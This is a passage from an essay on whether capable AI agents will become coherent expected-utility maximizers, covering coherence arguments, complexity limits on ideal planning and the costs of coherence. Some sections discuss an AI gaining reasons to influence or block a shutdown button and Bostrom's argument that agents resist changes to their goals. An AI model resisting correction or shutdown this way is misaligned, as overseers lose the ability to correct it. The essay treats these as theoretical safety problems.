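Arbital lists several other ways the argument could fail. A training process might produce a very capable agent while reliably overlooking one kind of incoherence. That incoherence would last only if the agent tolerated it instead of removing it later. A predictable incoherence might also be harmless, meaning that nobody could use it to make the agent waste resources or accept a worse outcome. The agent would then have no reason to spend even a little computation on repairing it.

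There are so many possible designs that some might escape the argument. There could also be a better way to make decisions that violates the axioms and that humans have not discovered. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously, partly because an advanced agent cannot apply probability theory and decision theory exactly and must use some substitute. But to predict a specific incoherence on these grounds, a person would need to know the better method, and that method would have to lead to behavior like the circular taxi rides.

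The argument also assumes that if people cannot predict any specific violation of coherence, they should reason about the agent as though it were coherent. Yudkowsky knows of no relevant case where this assumption fails, but it is a weak point. A commuter who cannot predict which days a bus will be late would still be unwise to plan on it always arriving on time. Likewise, expected-utility maximization may be the best guess about any one of an agent's choices, but a plan that depends on a thousand such guesses should allow for errors.

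Yudkowsky advises against describing future agents as visibly incoherent, but he also says that a method of building AI safely should not depend on the agent becoming coherent unless there are other safeguards. He allows that developers could build a predictably incoherent agent if that helped with safety, though he expects this to be difficult.

### Whether any behavior counts as coherent

A different objection is that Yudkowsky's conclusion is true but empty. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah accepts that powerful agents will look coherent to people. He points out that every possible agent maximizes some utility function, including a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Then define

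$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent earns 1 at every step by doing what it would have done anyway, and any other behavior earns less. The twitching robot is therefore a perfect maximizer, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. If the theory permits utilities like these, knowing that an AI will maximize expected utility doesn't help people predict what it will do.

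Bales uses the same trick to justify the behavior of an agent that pays a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot most at the second, and an apple most at the third. He concludes that the theory becomes informative only if there are limits on the utility functions and probabilities an AI can have, since strange enough beliefs can also justify any behavior.

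In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined two ways to set such limits. If utilities can depend on the whole history of the world, the taxi passenger may prefer histories in which it travels in a circle. If utilities can depend only on the state of the world at one moment, the round trip looks like a mistake, but some sensible goals are ruled out too. For example, a writer might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment wouldn't be enough to determine whether she had succeeded. Strictly speaking, the passenger also never completes a circle, because it comes back slightly older and with memories of the trip, which is a different state from the one it started in.

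A more promising reply lets utilities depend on history, but only on features that matter to some process that shapes agents, such as training, human design or natural selection. It groups together histories that no such process is likely to distinguish, and requires the agent's utility to be the same for every history in a group. No designer or training process selects for the exact pattern of the robot's random twitches, so histories that differ only in that pattern belong to the same group, and no permitted utility function favors one over another. The writer's goal is still permitted, because people care whether anyone reads a book.

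An example on Arbital shows the effect of restricting what utility can depend on. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If her utility can depend on the pleasure of trading, she may have done very well. But if it depends only on the fruit she ends up with, and she likes apples, she has lost three apples for nothing, and no relative values for apples and oranges make all her trades consistent.

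Even with this restriction, the argument works only if the agent cares about some of the differences between groups, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes maximizes its utility whatever it does. With that assumption added, an agent that kept paying for taxi rides or losing apples would count against the claim that advanced agents will look coherent, so the claim is no longer empty.

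Yudkowsky has replied to Shah along similar lines. He argues that when developers train an AI in an environment that grades it on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles get lower grades. He thinks natural selection worked the same way, and that this explains why animals mostly behave as though they have ranked desires. The reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it makes the argument depend on facts about training. Developers who grade an AI partly on how it behaves along the way, such as whether it follows instructions or obeys the law, may get an agent that is coherent but cares about much more than final outcomes. Ngo responded to the idea of restricting outcomes by saying that coherence arguments add little once people are arguing from facts about which goals to expect.

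### The case in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, presented their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, says that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. This definition does not mention expected utility, and it avoids the objection about the twitching robot because the robot does not steer toward anything. But it is weaker than coherence, since an agent could steer reliably toward most of its goals and still have a few circular preferences.

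The case still relies on computing power becoming easier to add. *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views, contrasts AI with human evolution, in which the width of the birth canal limited brain size. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. This supports the claim that computational limits will recede, but not the claim that those limits are the main cause of incoherence.

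Other parts of the supplement, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), use utility functions as simplified models. One problem is to design an AI that maximizes one utility function until somebody presses a button, then maximizes another, and never tries to influence whether the button gets pressed. An obvious solution is to combine the functions, so that utility equals the first if the button stays unpressed and the second if it is pressed. But the AI then has a reason to get the button pressed if the second function is easier to satisfy, and to prevent that if it is harder. Developers could rescale the functions so that the AI expects the same utility either way, but the balance would disappear as soon as the AI suffered a setback.

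Yudkowsky and Soares complain that such puzzles led many people to think the two of them expect AI to be simple and mathematical. They reason that if an AI that lets people correct it had a natural design, a simple version should appear in the mathematics, so trouble in the models suggests trouble in real systems. Expected utility has a different role here than it did in 2015. They now draw lessons about planning from expected-utility models without first arguing that real systems will satisfy the axioms.

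Whether those lessons carry over to real systems depends on how closely the systems resemble the models, which commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* dispute. One critic argues that the axioms describe people, companies, states and language models poorly and ignore the physical resources that computation requires. A defender compares the theorems to Newton's theory of gravity, which makes useful predictions even though it is not the final theory. Another critic answers that physicists know when Newton's theory is accurate, whereas no simple rule identifies when an agent will act like an expected-utility maximizer. Yudkowsky's 2015 argument offers a rough rule, which is to treat a highly optimized agent as coherent unless one can name the violation beforehand. But the rule gives no estimate of how large unforeseen violations might be.

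## The reply that ideal decision-making stays intractable at any scale

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both expect computational limits to matter less as machines improve. Some researchers in economics and cognitive science argue that these limits will always matter for ideal decision-making, because the work of finding the best option can grow much faster than any realistic supply of computing power. A better machine would solve slightly larger problems exactly but still fail on the rest. These researchers were writing mainly about people, but the mathematics applies equally to machines.

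### How far extra computing power extends a plan

Omohundro's formula for the rational action compares every sequence of actions with every sequence of sensations. Suppose that an agent has 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step. Each further step then multiplies the number of combinations by about 10 × 10 = 100. A machine that can check a trillion combinations can plan 6 steps ahead, and a machine a million times more powerful can plan 9. In general, if computing power grows by a factor of *k*, the number of extra steps is roughly

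$$\Delta n=\frac{\log k}{\log (S \times A)}$$

where *S* is the number of possible observations and *A* the number of possible actions. Computing power has to keep multiplying for the plan to keep lengthening by the same amount.

Physics limits how long that can go on. According to *The future of growth*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the best possible one-kilogram computer would outperform an ordinary one by about forty orders of magnitude. The agent in the example could use it to plan 20 steps further. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that even a civilization colonizing space at the speed of light could keep doubling its processing power every two years for only about 600 years, which would add about 45 steps.

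After that, growth would be much slower. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) supposes that the speed of light lets an agent increase its resources only at a polynomial rate. Bostrom was asking whether such an agent would ever stop acquiring resources, but the same limit would also slow its gains in planning. An agent that expands in all directions reaches a volume that grows at most with the cube of time, so multiplying its resources by 100 requires its total expansion time to grow about 4.6-fold. If it gained its latest planning step after 1,000 years, it would gain the next three at about 4,600, 21,500 and 100,000 years.

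These figures are for brute force, and an agent often has better methods. If it can always see which state the world is in, it can work backward from the final step and record the best action for each state. The work then grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 × 100 = 1 billion operations, which a fast machine can do in a second. Showing that planning is intractable therefore requires results that cover every possible method.

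### Formal results on planning and inference

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved such a result in 1987. Their planning problems specify a finite set of states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the penalty for each step. If the agent sees the state, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time. If the agent gets only partial information about the state, finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the plan has fewer steps than there are states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any problem in the class.

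Hidden states make planning harder because the right action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With 10 possible clues at each step, there are 10^20 possible histories after 20 steps, and the agent may need a different response to each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, no agent limited to polynomial time and memory at each step can act optimally on some problems, even with unlimited calculation done in advance. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later proved that when plans have no fixed length, no algorithm on any machine can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

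An agent also has to calculate the probabilities that go into its plans. A common way to represent them is a belief network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows showing which facts directly influence which others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard in general. The proof turns a logical formula into a network in which each variable is a coin flip and further nodes compute whether the flips make the formula true. The last node has a nonzero probability of being true only if some combination of flips makes the formula true, so a fast way to calculate that probability would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability. Fast exact methods do exist for networks with at most one path between any two nodes.

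Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these probabilities is NP-hard too. In Cooper's network, an estimate guaranteed to be within 10 percent of the true value must be zero when the true value is zero and positive otherwise, which is enough to solve satisfiability. An agent that only needs to be within one percentage point can simulate the network thousands of times and count the results. But this stops working when the agent has to reason from rare evidence, because almost none of the simulations will contain that evidence.

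All these results count against the claim that sufficiently capable agents will choose exactly as expected-utility maximizers would in every situation. Dagum and Luby's result also limits the weaker claim that agents will approximate the ideal, since it describes a task that has no good general approximation unless P = NP.

### The case against Savage's framework

In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) use the argument against Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, which starts from an agent's preferences among all the acts available to it. They argue that in many, if not most, decisions, neither people nor machines can have the preferences Savage required.

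They first challenge completeness. A shopper who can buy any combination of 10 goods has 2^10 = 1,024 bundles to rank, and an American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods. They put the number of comparisons for 10 goods at up to 102 million, but that figure is the number of ways to rank ten items with ties allowed. Comparing every pair of bundles takes 523,776 comparisons, and an ordinary sorting method needs only about 10,000. A shopper who values each good separately can compare any two bundles by adding up the values, without ranking all the bundles first. Completeness alone can therefore take little computation, but finding the best of 2^*n* bundles is computationally demanding.

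Their knapsack example illustrates this better. There are 10 items, each with a value and a weight, and the pack can hold a total weight of 265. A sensible rule of thumb is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first. This fills the pack to 223 with items worth 322, and then nothing else fits. The best selection is a different set of three items, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. With 10 items, a computer can check every selection, but the general problem is NP-hard.

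Bossaerts and colleagues then add a bet on each item that pays one dollar if the item belongs to the best selection. A fully coherent agent would already know which three bets pay, just as it would know Savage's remote digit of π. A limited agent could try random selections and adjust its beliefs after each one, but in their simulation the beliefs were still fluctuating after 30 tries. Listing every way to fill the pack takes 82 tries, while random sampling, with each selection equally likely, takes about 244 for a 95 percent chance of having seen the best one. An agent that updates its beliefs coherently can still learn more slowly than one that thinks about the structure of the problem.

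In an experiment on this task with 10 to 12 items, about 77 percent of participants found the best selection when the rule of thumb was enough to reach it. About 7 percent did when they had to choose four items correctly before the rule could complete the selection. This is evidence about human limits only, since a laptop can check all 4,096 subsets of 12 items in an instant. Machines face the same difficulty only when there are more items.

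Bossaerts and colleagues also question Omohundro's proposal that a limited agent could at least divide its thinking time optimally. Many models of how minds allocate effort assume that the mind solves an optimization problem, and that problem can be as intractable as the original decision.

### Whether acting "as if" avoids the problem

Many economists and psychologists would answer that nobody has to do these calculations. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compared people to birds, which fly without knowing aerodynamics. Similarly, an as-if maximizer only has to make the right choices, by whatever means. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues considered five ways to understand this defense and concluded that none avoids the problem, assuming P ≠ NP.

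Proponents of this reply mainly argue that the intractability lies in the task of matching situations to correct choices, however an agent does it. If matching every situation to its best choice is NP-hard, no procedure can do it in polynomial time, whether the procedure is explicit arithmetic, unconscious habit or activity in a neural network. Relying on physical processes instead of computation does not help either. No claim that soap bubbles or folding proteins quickly solve NP-hard problems has held up.

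Perhaps evolution or training could compute the answers in advance, so that the agent only has to look them up. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this would avoid the problem, but think it implausible for most human abilities. People can understand an unlimited number of new sentences and situations, and no earlier process could have stored a response to each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result about preparation raises the same difficulty for machines.

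A defender could also say that agents use heuristics, which are rules of thumb, or approximation algorithms, which guarantee an answer within some distance of the best one. A heuristic for an intractable problem must give the wrong answer in infinitely many cases, and in those cases an agent that relies on it does not choose as a maximizer would. Approximation algorithms support the defense better, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that few of the problems that matter for cognition have fast ones.

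They do accept a narrower version of the defense. An agent might match the ideal within a normal range of situations and depart from it elsewhere, just as a bird flies well in ordinary weather and badly in a violent storm. A problem that is intractable in general can become manageable if certain features stay small. Bales relies on this idea when he claims a resemblance to the ideal only in situations an agent is likely to meet.

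The intractability argument therefore works against the claim that capable agents will maximize expected utility in every situation. It is weaker against the claim that they will do so in the situations they actually meet, because those could all be easy. The argument also assumes that the agent's utility function is already fixed. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, as Shah's example of the twitching robot showed, and the robot maximizes its own with no effort. Complexity theory rules out fast, exact maximization only when the goal and environment make the best choice hard to find.

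### Environments that contain other capable agents

The reply becomes stronger when an agent has rivals. Omohundro's formula takes the probability of each possible future as given, but an agent whose future depends on a rival must predict what the rival will do. Suppose two competing trading systems each get a million times more computing power and use it to plan three steps further ahead. Each now faces a competitor whose behavior depends on a longer calculation. Neither can predict the other by running a full copy of it, because the copy would be running a copy of the first system, and so on without end.

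Planning can be just as hard for agents that cooperate. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that when two agents share a goal but each sees only its own observations, finding the best joint plan over a limited number of steps takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. This result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, whereas the results about belief networks, and about hidden states over a limited number of steps, imply intractability only if such assumptions hold.

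Better hardware may therefore not bring an agent's decisions any closer to the ideal if the agents around it have the same hardware, because they also become harder to predict. This undermines the claim that agents approach expected-utility maximization as their resources grow. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's claim that people will be unable to predict an advanced agent's incoherence, since people do not become more capable along with the agents.

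### Worst cases and typical cases

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers the related argument that computational complexity will keep AI from having large effects on the world. He first objects that hardness results usually concern methods that must find the exact answer in every case, including the worst. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities exactly. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, they have found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible.

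Some planning problems are just as manageable. One program turned an airport planning problem into a logical formula with 1.46 million variables and 141.54 million clauses, and found a plan for 85 time steps. With 10 actions and 10 observations per step, a brute-force search over 85 steps would have had to check 10^170 combinations. But the airport problem had no hidden states or chance events, which make the problems studied by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis hard.

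Researchers do not know how often real decisions are computationally hard. Bossaerts and colleagues report that the hardest cases of several NP-hard problems fall within a narrow range of certain measurable features. They add that little is known about where everyday cases fall, and that many of the real-world cases researchers have studied are hard.

Opponents can also make worst cases more common. Gwern mentions Quicksort, a method for sorting lists that is usually fast but slow on certain inputs, which an attacker can supply on purpose. Similarly, a rival who wants to exploit an agent has a reason to steer it toward decisions it handles badly. Typical difficulty is therefore a good guide when an agent has no such rival, but a less reliable one when it does.

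*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Gwern and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. That claim is too strong. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially if one considers the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. That average difficulty is also the most relevant measure for the claim that agents will approximate expected-utility maximization, but most of the results on planning and inference don't measure it.

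### Coarser descriptions and approximate answers

An agent can also make its problem smaller. Bales observes that expected-utility maximization is tractable for an agent that describes the world and its options coarsely enough. Suppose the agent with 10 actions and 10 observations sorts the actions into two groups and the observations into two groups. Each step now multiplies the work by 4 instead of 100, so a machine that can check a trillion combinations can plan about 20 steps ahead instead of 6.

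An agent that groups situations together ignores the differences within each group. A driver who classifies all weather as "dry" or "wet" can plan a longer trip but will treat drizzle and a flood alike. The driver's choices may satisfy every axiom if roads are described only as dry or wet. Described in more detail, the same choices may include driving into a flood to save a minute, although the driver would gladly give up a minute to avoid one. Coarse descriptions therefore support the claim that agents approximate the ideal, but not the claim that they match it in every situation. An observer who knows which groups the driver uses can also predict where the driver will go wrong.

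Somebody also has to choose the groups. Bossaerts and colleagues warn that if this choice is part of the decision, the agent needs a description of that larger decision, which can lead to an infinite regress. Designers or a training process can end the regress by fixing the groups in advance, but then the agent depends on the quality of those groups.

Instead of simplifying the problem, an agent could accept an approximate answer. The knapsack problem, which Bossaerts and colleagues use as their main example, is one of the easiest NP-hard problems to approximate. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim showed in 1975 that a polynomial-time method can come within any chosen percentage of the best value, so an agent can find a near-optimal solution even when finding the best one is intractable. Even the rule of thumb reaches 322 out of 375, or about 86 percent, in the 10-item example.

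In 2001 Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved that, for several versions of planning with hidden states, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within a fixed factor of the best one unless certain complexity classes are equal. A method without a guarantee may still work well on most of the problems an agent meets. But whether it does depends on the environment, so more computing power alone does not ensure success.

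Bales counts computational costs among the reasons to doubt that advanced AI will be fully immune to exploitation, though he does not think they are decisive. Camara's theorems also show that an agent may get close to the best value by making choices that violate the axioms.

### What a small advantage is worth

Gwern's other main objection is that a small improvement in problem-solving can have large effects. Planning three steps further can decide a contest, even if it takes a million times more computing power. He compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was about 2882, with Komodo, a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 percent against Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time.

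Chess also shows that a problem's intractability does little to keep machines from surpassing people at it. If the rules are extended to boards of any size, finding the best move provably takes exponential time, yet chess programs have played far better than any human for years. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that machines would not have to solve NP-hard problems quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need heuristics that, though imperfect, are better than the ones evolution gave people.

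This is a good answer to anyone who infers from complexity theory that AI will stay weak. It does not show that more capable agents are more coherent. Komodo beats Carlsen while playing far from perfectly, and we can't tell from the comparison whether its remaining errors follow a consistent pattern. The example does fit Yudkowsky's claim about prediction, because a human opponent who could predict Komodo's mistakes would not lose so often.

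### The complexity results of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved or overturned several long-standing conjectures about hard problems. A defender of the convergence argument might hope that better algorithms will also overcome the intractability of ideal decision-making. How far these results support that hope depends on the size and kind of each advance.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about the speed of basic algorithms. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and for decades nobody had lowered the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of *n* points on a map, which took about *n*³ steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered a faster algorithm, which Alman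 and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a list of a billion numbers, the new method for 3SUM reduces the work by a factor of

$$\left(10^9\right)^{2-1.9992}=10^{0.0072}\approx 1.017$$

This is a gain of under 2 percent, leaving aside constant factors, which could easily cancel it out. For the method to halve the work, the list would have to contain about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

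Finding shortest paths is a kind of planning for an agent that knows the whole map. But both problems already had polynomial-time solutions, so the result did not make an intractable problem tractable. The new algorithm also does not speed up satisfiability in general. The AI-discovered methods for 3-SAT do, but they still take more than polynomial time.

The refutation does weaken one kind of evidence, which is that many people have tried and failed to find faster methods. Many researchers believed these problems were hard partly for that reason, until an AI system found a faster method. Anyone who believes a decision problem is hard because of similar failures should be somewhat less confident. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also point out that a proof linking two problems works in both directions. Researchers had used such links to argue that many problems were hard, and the same links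 now give faster methods for many of them at once.

The next result, VP ≠ VNP, confirmed that a problem was hard. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. Its formula is that of the determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, with every minus sign changed to a plus. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, gives the example of a three-by-three table containing 1 to 9 in order, whose determinant is 0 and permanent is 450. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables, but the proofs establish that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the permanent. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), the best previous lower bound for a table with *m* rows was about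 *m*² log *m*, barely more than the number of entries.

Permanents can matter for decisions because they count possibilities. Suppose a table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. Its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different suitable job. An agent that considers all these assignments equally likely needs such counts to calculate the exact probability that a particular worker gets a particular job.

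The new theorem rules out doing this quickly by only adding and multiplying whole entries. An ordinary computer can also manipulate the entries' individual binary digits, and Gil notes that a shortcut of that kind remains possible. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that an algebraic method must give the right formula for any numbers at all, while an ordinary program only has to handle strings of 0s and 1s, so it has more possible shortcuts. An agent also may not need the exact count. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time method that uses random sampling to approximate the permanent of any table without negative entries. The theorem therefore adds some support to the case against exact maximization but does not affect the case for approximate maximization.

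P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Varun Kanade of Oxford University, quoted by Zhang (2026) in *Science and Technology Daily*, thinks solving it will take new mathematical methods. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm what the reply already assumes, but we would still not know how often agents meet hard cases or how well they can approximate the answers. A proof that P = NP would change more, since even the knapsack problem would then have an exact polynomial-time method, though that method might still be too slow to use. Even then, planning with hidden states could remain intractable, and Bernstein's problem of two cooperating agents certainly would.

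## The reply that capability can grow without coherence

Intractability limits how coherent an agent can be, but some philosophers and AI researchers also doubt that an agent would gain much from coherence. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still gives as one reason to expect coherence that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. It also lists the assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback of this picture. The doubters think that more computing power would not be enough to make an agent coherent, because the agent could still have better uses for that power than making its preferences consistent.

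Bales makes the most detailed case that capability can grow without coherence. He disputes the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, which the convergence argument depends on. He grants that if being exploitable makes a system less capable, optimization pressure should make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise have been. But the claim that they will become fully immune is much stronger, and Bales thinks the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh its benefits.

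### Successful organizations with circular preferences

Companies compete hard with each other, so one might expect competition to have eliminated exploitable ways of making decisions. Yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can give a company circular preferences even when every director's own preferences are consistent. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol must choose among three sites for the head office:

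| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. If the board would pay $10,000 for each move to a site it preferred, it could move from Y to X to Z and back to Y, and be $30,000 poorer.

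Boards seldom lose money like this. Only 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of the directors' rankings (about 6 percent) produce a circle. Boards also tend not to reopen a decision they have just made. This prevents the loss but leaves the preferences circular, and it makes the result depend on the order of the votes. If the board compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, it picks Z, but if it starts with Y and Z, it picks X.

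Bales infers that this kind of exploitability either does little harm in practice or comes with benefits that outweigh the harm. He makes the same point about democracies, which compete for economic and military power even though a change of government can reverse a country's preferences. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

These examples are evidence that strong competition can leave a well-known form of incoherence in place, but he does not treat them as decisive. A company's circular preferences come from directors with different views, and the designers of a single AI system might find its circular preferences easier to remove.

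### What immunity to exploitation is worth

An agent loses nothing from a series of bad trades that it never encounters. To exploit an AI's circular preferences, someone must know about them, want to exploit them, and have the means to do so. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can make the offers. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an outsider learns of the preferences, a 50 percent chance that such a person would want to exploit them, and a 10 percent chance that this person would have the means. The chance of exploitation is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If exploitation would cost the AI 1 million dollars, preventing it is worth at most about 10,000 dollars.

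The risk could be higher for an AI than for a person. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain an AI's source code, which could reveal its preferences in detail. An agent can also lose money without an adversary, as the taxi passenger did. But this gives the agent a reason to fix only the circular preferences that are likely to lead to losses in ordinary events.

Coherence also provides little protection against the usual ways people take advantage of each other. A fraudster lies about what is for sale, an investor profits from knowing the market better than the seller, and an employer or a government may have more power. A perfectly coherent agent can still buy a worthless mine if the seller has faked the survey. Someone who can't profit from inconsistencies in an agent's preferences can try one of these methods instead.

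In 2012, Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion about beliefs. He was discussing Dutch books, which are sets of bets, like those in Omohundro's roulette example, that lose money whatever happens. An agent that assigns a probability of 60 percent to both rain and no rain will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it stays dry, so it pays $1.20 to get back $1. Bostrom denied that this possibility gives agents "strong general instrumental reasons" to remove all incoherence from their beliefs. An agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose, and tolerating some incoherence may save it mental effort or help it make a better impression on others.

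This concession is notable because Bostrom argued in the same paper that most intelligent agents will want to improve their own thinking, though only in ways that serve their goals. His remark is about beliefs, so it does not directly cover circular preferences. It also understates how hard it is to refuse bets, since many ordinary decisions resemble them. A farmer who thinks drought and flood each have a 60 percent chance of happening in a season, when at most one of them can happen, may overpay for insurance against both.

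### What coherence costs

Bales weighs these benefits against several drawbacks. Coherence requires computation, though an agent can reduce the amount by describing the world more coarsely. Effort that goes into making a system coherent also can't be used for anything else. An AI that trades shares might protect its money better by learning more about finance than by removing its circular preferences, because it will meet many well-informed investors and perhaps nobody who knows about those preferences. Bales concedes that enough optimization pressure might eventually improve a system in every way at once, so this second drawback could disappear. He leaves open whether real systems will ever be under that much pressure.

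Another problem arises when an AI builds its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If it keeps the first two and prefers A to C, it will pay to replace C with A, which its maker considers a change for the worse.

How much this matters depends on how often the successor can switch from C to A. Suppose, for illustration, that each switch costs 10 dollars and that the maker considers A to be 50 dollars worse than C. Each switch then costs the maker 60 dollars by its own standards, so 100 switches a year cost it 6,000 dollars. A successor with the maker's circular preferences would refuse to switch, but it might pay 10 dollars for each of the three trades in a full circle, or 30 dollars in total. It would have to go around 200 times a year to lose as much. If the choice between A and C came up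 only once a year, two trips around the circle would match the loss.

A maker would therefore do best to break the circle at the pair of options that matters least. The example also assumes that the maker cares which outcome occurs, whoever brings it about. A maker that cared only about its own possessions would not mind what its successor bought.

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. But if its preferences conflict, it also has a reason to preserve the conflict. Agents don't always act on that reason, and Bostrom notes that some people want to revise their goals because the goals are inconsistent.

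### Richer preferences are harder to keep consistent

Optimization pressure might even make agents less coherent. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and can have preferences about all of them, which gives it more opportunities to be inconsistent. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2022), illustrates this with a person choosing among three cars, all with automatic transmissions:

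| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A simple rule is to buy the cheapest car and consider safety only when two prices are equal. This rule always ranks C first, B second and A third, which is coherent, but a buyer following it would accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar. A better rule is to choose the safer car when the prices differ by less than 1,000 dollars, and the cheaper car otherwise. Under this rule the buyer picks A over B and B over C, because the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer. But A costs 1,200 dollars more than C, so the buyer picks C over A, which makes the preferences circular.

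A buyer with more time could avoid the circle by putting a price on safety. If each star is worth 500 dollars, subtracting the value of the stars from the prices gives 17,000 dollars for A, 17,300 for C and 17,350 for B, so the buyer would prefer A to C and C to B. The example therefore applies only to buyers with limited time or attention, and more computing power would help them.

In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024), the longer paper behind the essay, Thorstad adds that agents often do better when they use several methods of making decisions. A shopper might compare two cereals carefully once, buy the winner out of habit for months, and then compare them again. If the first winner has meanwhile become smaller and more expensive, the shopper will buy it one week and reject it the next, even though neither cereal changed between those two weeks. A shopper who never compared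 them again would be more consistent but would keep buying the worse cereal.

The number of possible circles in an agent's preferences also rises quickly as the agent distinguishes more outcomes. With 10 outcomes, 120 sets of three could form a circle, and with 1,000 outcomes, about 166 million could. An agent avoids all of these circles if it scores every outcome on a single scale, but one that has learned its preferences piecemeal, as people do, has no such scale.

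Comparisons between species fit this argument. In experiments, people have violated nearly every axiom of logic, probability and decision theory, while many other animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. Thorstad observes that finding incoherence in a rat is scientifically noteworthy. Exceptions include starlings, chimpanzees and bonobos. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that the pattern extends to machines and institutions.

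The psychologist Keith Stanovich attributes the difference to the complexity of human minds. People respond to the context of a choice, and they have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also wish not to want one. In one experiment, chimpanzees took whatever share a partner offered, whereas people often refuse a share that seems unfair.

Such a refusal looks incoherent only under some descriptions of the outcome. A person who would pick up a dollar from the street but refuses a dollar from a partner who is keeping nine has inconsistent preferences if the outcome is "getting a dollar", but may have consistent ones if the outcome includes how the partner divided the money. Some of the apparent difference between people and rats may therefore come from how researchers describe the options, and from the fact that they can offer people a far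 wider range of choices.

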